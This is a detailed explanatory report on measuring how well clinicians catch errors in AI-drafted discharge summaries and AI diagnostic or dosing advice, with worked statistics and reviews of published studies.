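| Correct drafts spoiled (*F*) | 5% | 40% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.90 | 0.51 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.70 | 0.00 |

If each hospital handled 10,000 drafts a year and 300 of them were wrong, doctors at each would miss 120 errors. Doctors at the first hospital would also spoil 485 good drafts, and those at the second would spoil 3,880.

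The same formulas help in judging a remedy. If the first hospital put up a notice telling doctors to be suspicious, it might lower their threshold by half a standard deviation without improving their judgement. They would then correct 77% of errors instead of 60%, but spoil 13% of good drafts instead of 5%. A manager who saw only the correction rate would conclude that the doctors had become better at finding errors. When errors are rare, the threshold seems to rise, as the research on rare targets found. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that AI recommendations can also shift the threshold for what counts as enough evidence, and so change which mistakes people make.

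A person and a software tool can catch similar shares of errors but raise false alarms at different rates. *Safety and Performance Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System* compared a human expert with software on 60 simulated cases involving imatinib, a cancer drug whose level in the blood doctors monitor. The expert caught 45% of the errors and raised no false alarms. The software caught 53% but also flagged 17% of the cases that had no errors. With so few cases, the uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so the study can't establish which was better.

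The first difficulty in using *d′* for drafts is that each doctor sees so few errors. A doctor who catches all four has a rate of 100%, for which Φ⁻¹ is infinite. Peh and colleagues deal with this by adding half a case to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, and likewise half a case to the false alarms and one to the good drafts. A doctor who catches all four errors and spoils none of 16 good drafts then has a *d′* of 3.2. A single miss would reduce it to 2.4, so the hospital should calculate *d′* for the whole group and not rank individuals.

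The second difficulty is that the theory assumes people look at the evidence before deciding. A doctor who never opens the medication chart has no evidence about apixaban, and so no threshold to apply. If only three doctors in ten open the chart, a single *d′* for the group doesn't accurately describe any of them. The logs of opened pages are more informative here.

A simpler measure, which does not use the normal curve, is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used it to score AI models, not clinicians, as judges of what other AI systems did in patient records. Each faulty run had a correct twin. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. When the error left the answer unchanged, they flagged faulty runs no more often than correct ones, so they scored about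 zero, though they would have looked vigilant if only the faulty runs they flagged had been counted.

The hospital can do the same, because different doctors saw the wrong and the correct version of the same patient's draft. If all ten changed the bisoprolol line when it was wrong, and one in ten changed it when it was right, the score for that error is 0.9. Comparing the same line in both versions is also fairer than comparing whole drafts, because a doctor could spoil any of dozens of facts in a correct draft but has only one inserted error to find in a wrong one.

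### Time spent

Testers measure the time from opening a draft to signing it, excluding any interruptions they staged. They should report the median separately for correct and wrong drafts, and for caught and missed errors. If doctors who restored the apixaban took two minutes longer than those who didn't, the hospital knows roughly how much time a proper check adds. An extra 90 seconds on each of 10,000 drafts a year would add up to 250 hours.

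Speed should not be part of the score. Peh and colleagues report time alongside the result, and only for people who reached the passing standard, because somebody who sends the AI's output without reading it will always be the fastest.

### How much of the advice a user takes

An advice tool often suggests a number, such as a dose. If testers record the doctor's answer before and after the advice, they can calculate the share of the advice taken:

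share = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer).

A doctor who plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 ml and settles on 150 ml has moved 50 ml of the 200 ml difference toward the advice, a score of 0.25. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely.

The ratio is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, because the denominator is then zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a psychological study that used the measure, excluded 2.3% of answers for this reason. The ratio can also fall below 0 if someone moves away from the advice, or exceed 1 if they overshoot it. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, cut it off at −1 and 1. Testers should state how they handled such cases.

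A low share can still be unsafe. Suppose a doctor intends to prescribe 2.5 mg of bisoprolol, the tool suggests 25 mg and the doctor settles on 5 mg. The share is only 0.11, but the patient gets double the intended dose. The share also depends on the size of the error. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* summarises research indicating that people tend to give less weight to advice that is far from their own view. An average share is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also report how far the advice was from the doctors' first answers.

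In the intensive care simulation, the share taken did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but physicians stopped unsafe advice almost three times as often as safe advice. The share was based on the physician's own prescription, whereas physicians were asked separately whether to let the AI's dose go ahead automatically. A hospital that used only the share would have concluded that these physicians could not tell safe advice from unsafe.

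For yes-or-no decisions, testers can sort the cases by who was right at the start. Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of images as benign or malignant, before and after AI advice, and reported two measures:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to the right answer, and it was 139 of 1,384, or 10%.
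- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept the right answer, and it was 487 of 569, or 86%.

The second figure means that wrong advice turned 82 correct answers into wrong ones, while good advice corrected 139 wrong answers. The net gain of 57 correct answers, out of about 5,350, is consistent with the study's reported improvement in accuracy of about one percentage point. These dermatologists lost more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, and overall accuracy alone would not have shown either loss.

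### Edits, overrides and stated trust

Once a tool is in use, a hospital can also easily track how much doctors edit its output, how often they override it and whether they say they trust it. These measures are poor substitutes for a test with known errors.

Clinicians edit AI drafts for many reasons. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edits that 73 clinicians made to AI-drafted notes. Some edits fixed apparent mistakes in names, doses or dates. Others added detail that a specialist would want, softened "due to" into "likely due to", or turned paragraphs into lists. The researchers could not determine why a clinician made a given edit, and did not assess whether the final note was correct. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes clinical, legal and workflow reasons for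 editing.

The amount of editing is no better a guide. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words in their drafts, against about 9% across all specialties. Yet all 26 drafts that these specialists rated got the top score for quality, although their editing was measured on a different, smaller set of notes. The most important edit in a summary may also be the smallest, since correcting bisoprolol from 25 mg to 2.5 mg takes one extra character. About 15% of the notes in the pilot went through unchanged, but this doesn't prove neglect, because many may have needed no changes.

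Override rates have the same weakness. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of warnings from prescribing software. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the warnings, and between 29% and 100% of those overrides were appropriate. In one study, doctors overrode allergy warnings and kidney function warnings at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate may not mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the numbers.

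Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, following it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Trust is an attitude, so someone may trust a tool and still check it, or distrust it and sign off on its output anyway because the queue is long. The literature on measuring reliance is based mostly on people with no expertise in the task, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments.

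### From 40 test results to errors per year

Suppose the hospital plans to use the tool for 10,000 of its 15,600 summaries in the first year, and 3% of the drafts contain a serious error. That makes 300 drafts with a serious error. If doctors miss 40% of these errors, as they did in the test, 120 summaries will go out with a serious error.

How far could chance have affected that figure? The textbook shortcut for a confidence interval works badly in small samples. In Festor and colleagues' study, a researcher playing the nurse tried to change the physicians' minds, and 95% of them did not budge. The reported interval ran from 87% to 103%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval, which Peh and colleagues suggest for reporting, stays between 0 and 100%. For an observed proportion *p* in *n* results, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

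[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 24 corrections out of 40, this gives a range of 45% to 74%. Doctors might therefore miss between 26% and 55% of serious errors, and between 79 and 166 serious errors could pass the check each year.

Even this range is too narrow, because the 40 results are not independent. Each doctor contributed four. A careful doctor may catch all four and a hurried one none, so four results from one person carry less information than one result from each of four people. Statisticians express the resemblance between one person's results as an intraclass correlation, which is 0 if results from the same doctor are no more alike than results from different doctors, and 1 if each doctor catches everything or nothing. With *m* results per doctor and a correlation of ρ,

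design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of results divided by the design effect. If the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 40 results provide as much information as 25 independent ones.

| Intraclass correlation | Effective sample | Correction rate (95% interval) | Serious errors missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45% to 74% | 79 to 166 |
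| 0.2 | 25 | 41% to 77% | 70 to 178 |
| 1 | 10 | 31% to 83% | 50 to 206 |

The hospital can't estimate the true correlation well from ten doctors, so it makes sense to try several values. Another method is to draw ten doctors at random from the ten, allowing repeats, recalculate the correction rate from all their results, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval. Ghafouri resampled whole tasks in the same way to keep related runs together.

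Results for the same draft resemble each other too. The hospital used only eight wrong drafts, and five doctors reviewed each one, so one unusually easy draft would raise five results. Peh and colleagues describe this as a long-standing problem in tests of practical work, where a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get.

The calculation so far assumes that exactly 3% of drafts have a serious error. If that figure came from a sample of 300 drafts, 9 of which had a serious error, its 95% interval would be 1.6% to 5.6%. Even if doctors missed exactly 40% of these errors, the number missed each year could then be anywhere from 63 to 224. A hospital with money for one more study might learn more by checking more of the tool's drafts than by testing more doctors.

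### How many results a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that doctors miss fewer than 5% of errors of a given kind, a hospital needs them to catch 59 out of 59, by the zero-failure formula used earlier for usability tests. If they caught ten out of ten, the result would still be compatible with a miss rate of 26%.

The 59 results have to be independent, for example from 59 doctors who each see the error once. If each doctor sees four such errors and the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the hospital needs about 95 catches, which takes 24 doctors.

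A test that allows no misses is also harsh on good users. Doctors who really miss only 2% of errors would get through 59 cases without a slip about 30% of the time. A larger test can tolerate a few misses and give the same assurance:

| Misses allowed | Independent results needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 4 | 181 |

With 181 results and up to four misses allowed, the same doctors would pass about 70% of the time. The hospital must choose its row before the test. If it starts with 59 results and adds more each time a doctor misses one, it gets several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

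Recruiting more doctors increases the effective sample more than showing each doctor more errors. At a correlation of 0.2, giving the ten doctors eight errors each instead of four would raise the effective sample from 25 to 33, while recruiting ten more doctors with four errors each would raise it to 50.

### Comparing the tool with unaided care

The figure of 120 wrong summaries a year needs a comparison, because doctors also make mistakes when they write summaries themselves. The hospital needs to know how many serious errors reach the GP with the tool and without it.

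Errors reach the GP by two routes when doctors use the tool. The doctor misses one of the tool's errors, or turns a correct draft into a wrong one. If *e* is the share of drafts with a serious error, *m* the share of those errors that doctors miss and *s* the share of correct drafts in which the doctor introduces a serious error,

serious errors per summary = *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *s*.

The first part is 0.03 × 0.4, or 1.2%. If one of the eight spoiled drafts in the test had ended up with a serious error, *s* would be 1/160 and the second part would be 0.6%, adding about 61 wrong summaries a year to the 120. A single case is a very weak basis for an estimate, but the example shows that false rejections can lead to serious errors as well as waste time.

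The total of 1.8% needs to be compared with the rate for doctors working unaided. If that rate were 3%, the tool would make discharge safer despite its errors, but if it were 1%, the tool would make discharge less safe, even if every doctor who used it said it helped.

Published comparisons of discharge summaries test an AI's draft against a doctor's finished work, but the hospital will send out an AI draft that a doctor has checked. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the AI's and physicians' narratives for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The AI's narratives were more likely to contain errors, though reviewers rated the potential for harm as low for both. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs without knowing who or what had written them.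 Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. A checked draft could be better than either version or could keep most of the AI's faults, and these studies don't measure which.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) has a design closer to what is needed. Ten resident physicians with limited time edited summaries of hospital stays, some written by an AI and some by physicians. Because both kinds of summary got the same check, any difference between the results can't be due to only one kind having had a second reader.

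For its own comparison, the hospital can use the ten extra doctors who write summaries without a draft. They should have the same patients, records and amount of time as the doctors who use the tool. The assessors should compare every signed summary with the record, without knowing which group it came from, and look for all serious errors, not only the four kinds that the testers inserted. If they looked only for the inserted errors, only the group with the tool would have any to find. They should also record each type of error separately, because doctors who write from scratch may make different errors from the tool, such as forgetting an X-ray rather than inventing a diagnosis.

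Comparing overall error rates directly would take far more summaries than the hospital can spare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1.2% and 2%, the hospital would need about 3,850 summaries in each group. It is more practical to choose patients whose records make mistakes more likely, such as those with a drug that the ward paused and restarted, and see which group makes more mistakes. This shows where the tool helps or harms, but not how much it changes the error rate across ordinary patients.

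### What carries a test result over to the ward

The estimate of 120 missed errors multiplies three numbers, and each multiplication assumes that the test resembled practice.

One assumption is that the tool makes the four kinds of error equally often. The testers inserted equal numbers of each, but the tool's own mix may differ. Suppose half its serious errors are missing medicines, a fifth are wrong doses, a fifth are missing follow-up requests and a tenth are false diagnoses. Weighting the miss rates in the first table by these shares gives an overall miss rate of 53% instead of 40%, or 159 missed errors a year. The hospital can make this correction without testing anyone again if it kept the results for each kind of error and has counted how often the tool makes each kind.

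The calculation also assumes that doctors will check as carefully on the ward as in the test, where one draft in five was wrong. At a 3% error rate, errors on the ward will be less than a sixth as common, and the mammography research suggests that people miss more when what they are looking for is rare. If doctors on the ward missed 60% of errors instead of 40%, the yearly number would rise from 120 to 180. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* also used test sets with a higher density of errors than real practice, where 117 of 800 consecutive reports had one. It recommends treating the test results as "stress-tested detection capability".

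A third assumption is that the tool's error rate and the doctors' miss rate are unrelated. Multiplying the two averages is only correct if that is true. But the tool probably makes more mistakes in summaries of long, complicated admissions, which are also the ones a tired doctor is least able to check in five minutes. The testers can look for this by comparing miss rates for the simplest and the most complicated of their invented patients.

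Finally, the calculation assumes that software updates and growing familiarity with the tool will not change the results. Most departures from these assumptions would increase the number of missed errors, so 120 is more likely to be too low than too high. The figure counts summaries that leave the hospital with a serious error, and fewer patients than that will come to harm.

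## What tests have found for drafted notes, summaries and messages

The doctors in the invented test corrected 60% of the errors. In published studies, clinicians have caught from 16% to more than 80% of errors, depending on who they were, what they were checking and what kind of error it contained. A hospital can't assume that any of these figures applies to its own doctors, but the studies do suggest which errors they are most likely to miss.

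### Errors that junior doctors accepted

The lowest detection rate comes from a study that *npj Digital Medicine* published in September 2026. In simulated encounters, junior clinicians were given medical information written by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Ashoo (2026) reports in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that they detected only 15.8% of the fabrications and that 13% of the clinicians found none. The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

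These clinicians apparently did not check high-stakes details, such as an anticoagulant, more carefully than low-stakes ones, such as the social history. This is the most worrying result for a hospital, because a hazard log relies most on the doctor's check where an error could do the most harm. Ashoo warns against applying the findings to experienced physicians.

General practice trainees did little better. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) describes a test in which 137 trainees at four Chinese hospitals judged GPT-4o's responses to questions from a medical exam. Half of the responses contained an error in either the answer or the explanation. The trainees marked each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain, in group sessions designed to stop them from looking anything up.

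The typical trainee rejected only 26% of the faulty answers, along with 14% of the sound ones. The paper's 86% "hit rate" is the share of sound answers accepted, not the share of errors caught. The trainees' overall accuracy was 55%, when guessing would give about 50%, and their sensitivity (*d′*) was 0.39. The criterion calculated from the two rejection rates is about 0.86, which means that the trainees were very reluctant to reject answers.

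In one respect, this was harder than checking a discharge summary, because the trainees had no record to compare the answers with. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when doctors check from memory than when they check against a record.

The study also gives a reason to doubt one assumption behind the hospital's yearly estimate, that the tool's error rate and the doctors' miss rate are unrelated. Experts judged 80% of GPT-4o's answers correct overall, but only 44% in the section on clinical cases. The trainees were also significantly worse at judging the answers in that section.

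### A trial in a children's emergency department

A randomised trial with real patients, reported in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), produced a better but very uneven result. Researchers at one paediatric emergency department assigned 153 children who were going home to two groups. Staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates for one group, and an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers drafted them for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

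The trial's main question was whether families understood the discharge information better, and they did not. But the researchers also looked at what clinicians did with the drafts:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Drafts that clinicians edited | 48 of 58 |
| Unsupported additions that they removed | 18 of 22 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations that they corrected | 6 of 22 |
| Final records, in both groups, with a seriously consequential discrepancy | 0 of 117 |

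A wrongly expanded abbreviation is, for example, "CP" written out as "cerebral palsy" when the doctor meant "chest pain".

Clinicians removed most of the invented material, but 16 wrong expansions stayed in the documents even though clinicians had edited 83% of the drafts. None of the remaining errors was judged seriously consequential. A hospital that pooled the two kinds of error would report that its clinicians corrected 24 of 44, or 55%, which understates how well they caught invented material and overstates how well they caught wrong expansions.

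The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The Wilson intervals run from 61% to 93% for the additions and from 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. They treat every error as independent, which probably makes them too narrow, but they are well apart. Both kinds of error came from the same tool in the same department, so differences in seniority or workload between hospitals can't explain the gap.

We can only guess why the clinicians did so much better with additions. A doctor who has just treated a child knows that nobody took an X-ray, so an invented one stands out. "Cerebral palsy" is a normal thing to read in a child's record, and a doctor might have to go back to the original note to see that it was wrong. Doctors also often cut drafts for length, so they may also have removed some unsupported additions without realising they were false, whereas they would have to notice an abbreviation error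 to correct it.

The 58 AI-drafted records had no serious discrepancies, which is reassuring, but by the zero-failure formula the true rate could still be as high as 5%. At that rate, the invented hospital would send out 10,000 summaries with serious errors in 500 of them. The analysis also did not include about a quarter of the children who entered the trial.

### Doctors who had just read the record

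Doctors also did well in a simulation in Seoul, reported in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025). Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past patients without AI, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same patients. The drafts came from a small model, Meta's Llama3-8B, which the team had trained further on medical text and the hospital's discharge cases.

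The team checked the 50 drafts and found one fabrication, an account of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it. The physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each drafted note, compared with 69.5 seconds when they wrote by hand. But they had written up the same patients shortly before, which gave them an advantage over a doctor signing a summary for a patient they don't know.

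Editing did not clearly improve the drafts' accuracy. Three other physicians, who didn't know which version they were reading, scored the unedited drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, the edited drafts 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. Perhaps the editors replaced some correct statements with wrong ones, which would count as false rejections. The evidence is weak because the raters often disagreed about correctness and the gap was no longer significant when the team used only each rater's first 50 cases. Still, the result is a reason to compare signed summaries with the unedited drafts as well as with unaided work.

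In a New York study, some errors remained in summaries of hospital stays even after residents had time to read the patient's record. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, gave ten resident physicians ten minutes with a patient's record, then three minutes to improve each of two summaries of the stay. An AI had written one summary and the patient's own doctors had written the other, but the residents didn't know which was which. Senior physicians then made 200 comparisons of the edited pairs.

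The senior physicians saw no difference in fabrications in 129 comparisons. They judged that the edited physician version had fewer in 52, usually only slightly, and preferred the edited AI version in 19. They attributed many of the AI's fabrications to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues call these results the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. Because the researchers asked for comparisons rather than counts, nobody can calculate what share of the fabrications the residents had caught.

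The most impressive result for human review comes from speech recognition, an older technology that turns spoken words into text. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many speech-recognition mistakes are misheard words that make the sentence read oddly. Mistakes by a model that composes its own sentences rarely stand out this way, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same improvement with a drafting tool.

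### Omissions

The evidence is mixed on whether people find omissions especially hard to spot. *For the record* also cites simulation studies in support of this common view, but Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in the Biro simulation caught omissions roughly as often as factual errors. When AI models did the checking, Fox and colleagues found a large gap between the two, and they suspect the weakness is specific to the models. The Biro simulation can't settle the question because it included only four wrong drafts.

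Clinicians do notice some omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on software that looks for omissions, cites a study by Kahl and colleagues in which clinicians flagged five fabrications and 46 omissions in 147 AI-written chart summaries, or about one omission for every three summaries. When the software listed possible omissions in summaries of 25 other hospital stays, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.64 per summary.

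The eighteenfold difference between the two figures suggests that clinicians will agree that a fact is missing far more often than they will think of it themselves. The figures don't give a detection rate, though, because the summaries were different and the second test counted an omission if a single clinician confirmed it. *CARE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small experiment with a similar tool. Three clinicians reviewed summaries and highlighted content that mattered. They had independently highlighted 52.2% of the material that the software flagged as omitted, although some of its flags may have been wrong. These clinicians were deliberately searching, and they were working on benchmark tasks rather than in a clinic.

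Doctors also disagree about what belongs in a summary. The Seoul team found six omissions in its 50 drafts and checked whether the notes physicians had written by hand included the same facts. In 21 of 36 cases, the physician had left the fact out too. The team concluded that these facts were of little importance. That is plausible, but busy doctors can also forget something important. The team didn't report whether the physicians restored the missing facts when they edited the drafts, so the study can't be used to compare how they handled omissions with how they handled the one fabrication.

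After the same three minutes of editing, the AI drafts in New York were more complete, with the senior physicians rating them an average of 3 points higher on a scale from −10 to 10. A drafting tool could therefore leave a hospital with more fabrications and fewer omissions than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on which facts are involved, since a missing anticoagulant would matter more than many events told in the wrong order.

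### What clinicians do with drafts in practice

Clinicians in a simulation have to deal with every draft, but in practice they can ignore drafts, and an error in an ignored draft harms nobody. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in live pilots clinicians used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Dutch-speaking clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from a blank page in 42% of cases, and only 227 messages, about a quarter, contained more than a tenth of the suggested text.

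The clinicians in the Dutch study had less opportunity to pass on an error than the physicians in the Biro simulation, many of whom sent wrong drafts unedited. This is reassuring only for hospitals whose staff barely use the tool, and people will be tempted to keep more of the text if the tool improves. The Dutch study also did not measure errors, so it does not show whether the sentences that clinicians kept were right.

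Users of AI scribes appear to keep most of the draft and add to it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors produced 248 notes, adding a median of 50 words to each and deleting a median of zero. The doctors therefore deleted nothing from at least half of the drafts, and any false statements in those drafts went into the record. The researchers didn't check the notes for errors, so the number of false statements is unknown.

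Guo and colleagues found that clinicians concentrated their edits in the patient's history and the plan, and made fewer in the physical examination and test results. The clinicians corrected drafts that gave the wrong side of the body, the wrong type of scan, or a hospital admission instead of an emergency department visit. In a separate study, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians' replacements added uncertainty more often than they removed it, so some clinicians evidently notice when a draft overstates certainty.

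Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes and found that two of them wrote up a physical examination after a telephone consultation, when none could have taken place. This is a reason to doubt that clinicians make few edits to the examination section simply because scribes get it right. The clinician who made the call would know the examination was invented, provided they read that part of the note. An invented examination would therefore be a good error to insert in a test, because a clinician who leaves it in has almost certainly not read the section.

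### Which differences the data support

Four studies allow a rate to be calculated for particular kinds of error:

| Source | Reviewers | Error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashoo | Junior clinicians in simulated encounters | Fabrications | 15.8% |
| *Integrating AI into clinical education* | General practice trainees, with nothing to consult | Faulty exam answers | 26% |
| Yesil | Clinicians in a children's emergency department | Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 27% |
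| Yesil | The same clinicians | Unsupported additions | 82% |
| Song and colleagues | Emergency physicians who had already written up the patients | One invented treatment | 83% |

The invented hospital's doctors would miss 253 of the tool's 300 serious errors a year if they performed as in the first row, and 55 if they performed as in the fourth.

The data support one explanation for this spread, the type of error. The main evidence is the emergency department trial, where everything else was the same. But an error's category alone predicts little about whether clinicians will catch it. The first, fourth and fifth rows all concern content that the AI made up, and clinicians caught between 16% and 83% of it. A doctor who treated the patient can tell that a splint was invented, but may need a textbook to rule out an invented medical fact.

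The rest of the spread may therefore come from differences in how well reviewers could know what was true. The two groups with the poorest results were judging general medical information, while the two with the best were checking facts about patients whose care they knew. This is a guess, because none of these studies gave some reviewers the source and withheld it from others. Hospitals may still want to be careful about who does the checking. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, a first-year doctor suggested that one intern could check and print the notes from the whole ward round so that the others could do urgent jobs. If that intern missed part of the round, they would have no memory of it to check the notes against.

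The evidence that inexperience explains the missed errors is weak. The junior groups did badly, but they also had different tasks, and neither study tested senior doctors on the same material. In Seoul, the physician who left the invented splint in the note was the least experienced of the six, but there would be a one-in-six chance of that even if experience made no difference. Individual habits may matter at least as much. Taylor and colleagues reported that in the Californian scribe pilot, some physicians changed an average of 1.9% of the words in their drafts and others up to 69.3%.

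No study in this group varied the time available, either. The Seoul physicians took about half a minute per note and caught the fabrication, while the New York residents had three minutes per summary and left some fabrications in. The New York summaries covered hospital stays of four to eight days and the Seoul notes covered single emergency visits, so this comparison doesn't show that working faster helps. Among the Chinese trainees, those who answered faster tended to object more readily, but that doesn't mean they judged better.

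Trainees who often used AI were more willing to object. This is a little surprising, since research on complacency suggests that familiarity makes people more trusting. But only 8% of the trainees, about 11 people, were frequent users, and they may have been sceptical to begin with.

### Older models and present tools

Suppliers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. The New York tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both groups of junior doctors saw output from GPT-4o. These models' rates and types of error don't carry over to present tools. For example, the New York tool had to summarize its own summaries because its models could take in only a limited amount of text, and this often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can take in more text at once and no longer need to do this, so events in the wrong order, one of the faults that the residents left in, should now be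 less common.

In a later pilot at Stanford, 11 senior hospital physicians received summaries of their patients' stays for ten weeks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the summaries, and the physicians could edit or ignore them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports a low potential for harm. Physicians' feedback mentioned some omissions and inaccuracies but few fabrications, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. This feedback is good evidence that the drafts were useful, but user feedback is poor evidence about the errors users miss.

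Some hospitals will not use the newest model. Both emergency departments ran a model on their own computers, and the Seoul team chose a small one partly to keep patient data inside the hospital. Errors typical of smaller models will stay relevant in hospitals that make the same choice.

The share of errors that clinicians miss depends partly on their habits, which don't change when a supplier updates its software. Users of a current tool have no obvious reason to notice a wrongly expanded abbreviation more often than the clinicians in the children's emergency department did. Those clinicians' success in catching unsupported additions is a less reliable guide to current tools, because a better model will probably make fewer additions, and those may fit the patient's story more closely and so be harder to recognise.

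## What tests have found for diagnostic and treatment advice

Test results for diagnostic and treatment advice are as uneven as those for summaries. This is despite doctors being able to compare a suggested diagnosis with their own view of the patient, which should make errors easier to catch. Intensive care physicians in one simulation stopped 83% of unsafe drug doses. In an experiment with heart sounds, physicians and final-year medical students agreed with the tool on 42% of recordings in a block where it was always wrong. The gap probably has more to do with the size of the errors and what participants had heard about the tool. Time pressure doesn't explain it, and neither does asking doctors to judge the case first.

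### Mammography software and the early experiments

An early type of advice tool marked suspicious areas on mammograms. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, the FDA approved the first commercial system in 1998, and by 2010 American radiologists used such software for about 74% of mammograms. On test sets with many cancers, the software alone found more of them than radiologists did. But large studies of screening records showed no significant improvement in radiologists' accuracy after they began using it. The software produced one or two false prompts per case, and few women who attend screening have cancer, so nearly every prompt a radiologist saw was false.

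*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested how incorrect prompts affect readers. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software's help. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the software had failed to mark half of those cancers correctly. Nineteen other readers saw the same mammograms without prompts and found a larger share of the cancers. The gap was widest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, which suggests that readers took a missing prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

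An overall average can hide this kind of harm. AuntMinnieEurope reports that a standard analysis of a larger British data set found no net effect of the prompts. When the researchers separated the results by reader skill and case difficulty, they found gains in some combinations and losses in others.

Later experiments used advice that researchers had deliberately made wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

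| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists scored within three percentage points of each other. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on correct suggestions would not have learned that the experienced ones were more than twice as likely to resist an error.

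*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* reports a pilot study in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. They missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI, but between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported an image as normal. Their false alarm rate rose from 51.4% without AI to more than 80% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. The high false alarm rate without AI suggests that the task was unlike ordinary practice, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

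Wrong advice did less damage in *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*. Forty-five ophthalmologists graded 120 photographs of the eye, first alone and then with AI judgements, 30% of which were deliberately wrong. Alone, they graded 48.4% of all the photographs correctly. With AI, they graded 63.9% correctly when its judgement was right and 47.9% when it was wrong. The photographs with wrong advice may have been easier or harder than the rest, so comparing these scores with the unaided score may not show the exact effect of the advice.

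Counting how often doctors agree with a wrong tool can exaggerate its influence, because doctors and software often make the same mistake independently. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 56% of physicians' diagnoses matched the AI's list in cases where the list was wrong. But across all cases, 55% of diagnoses by physicians who never saw the list were on it, compared with 70% for those who saw it.

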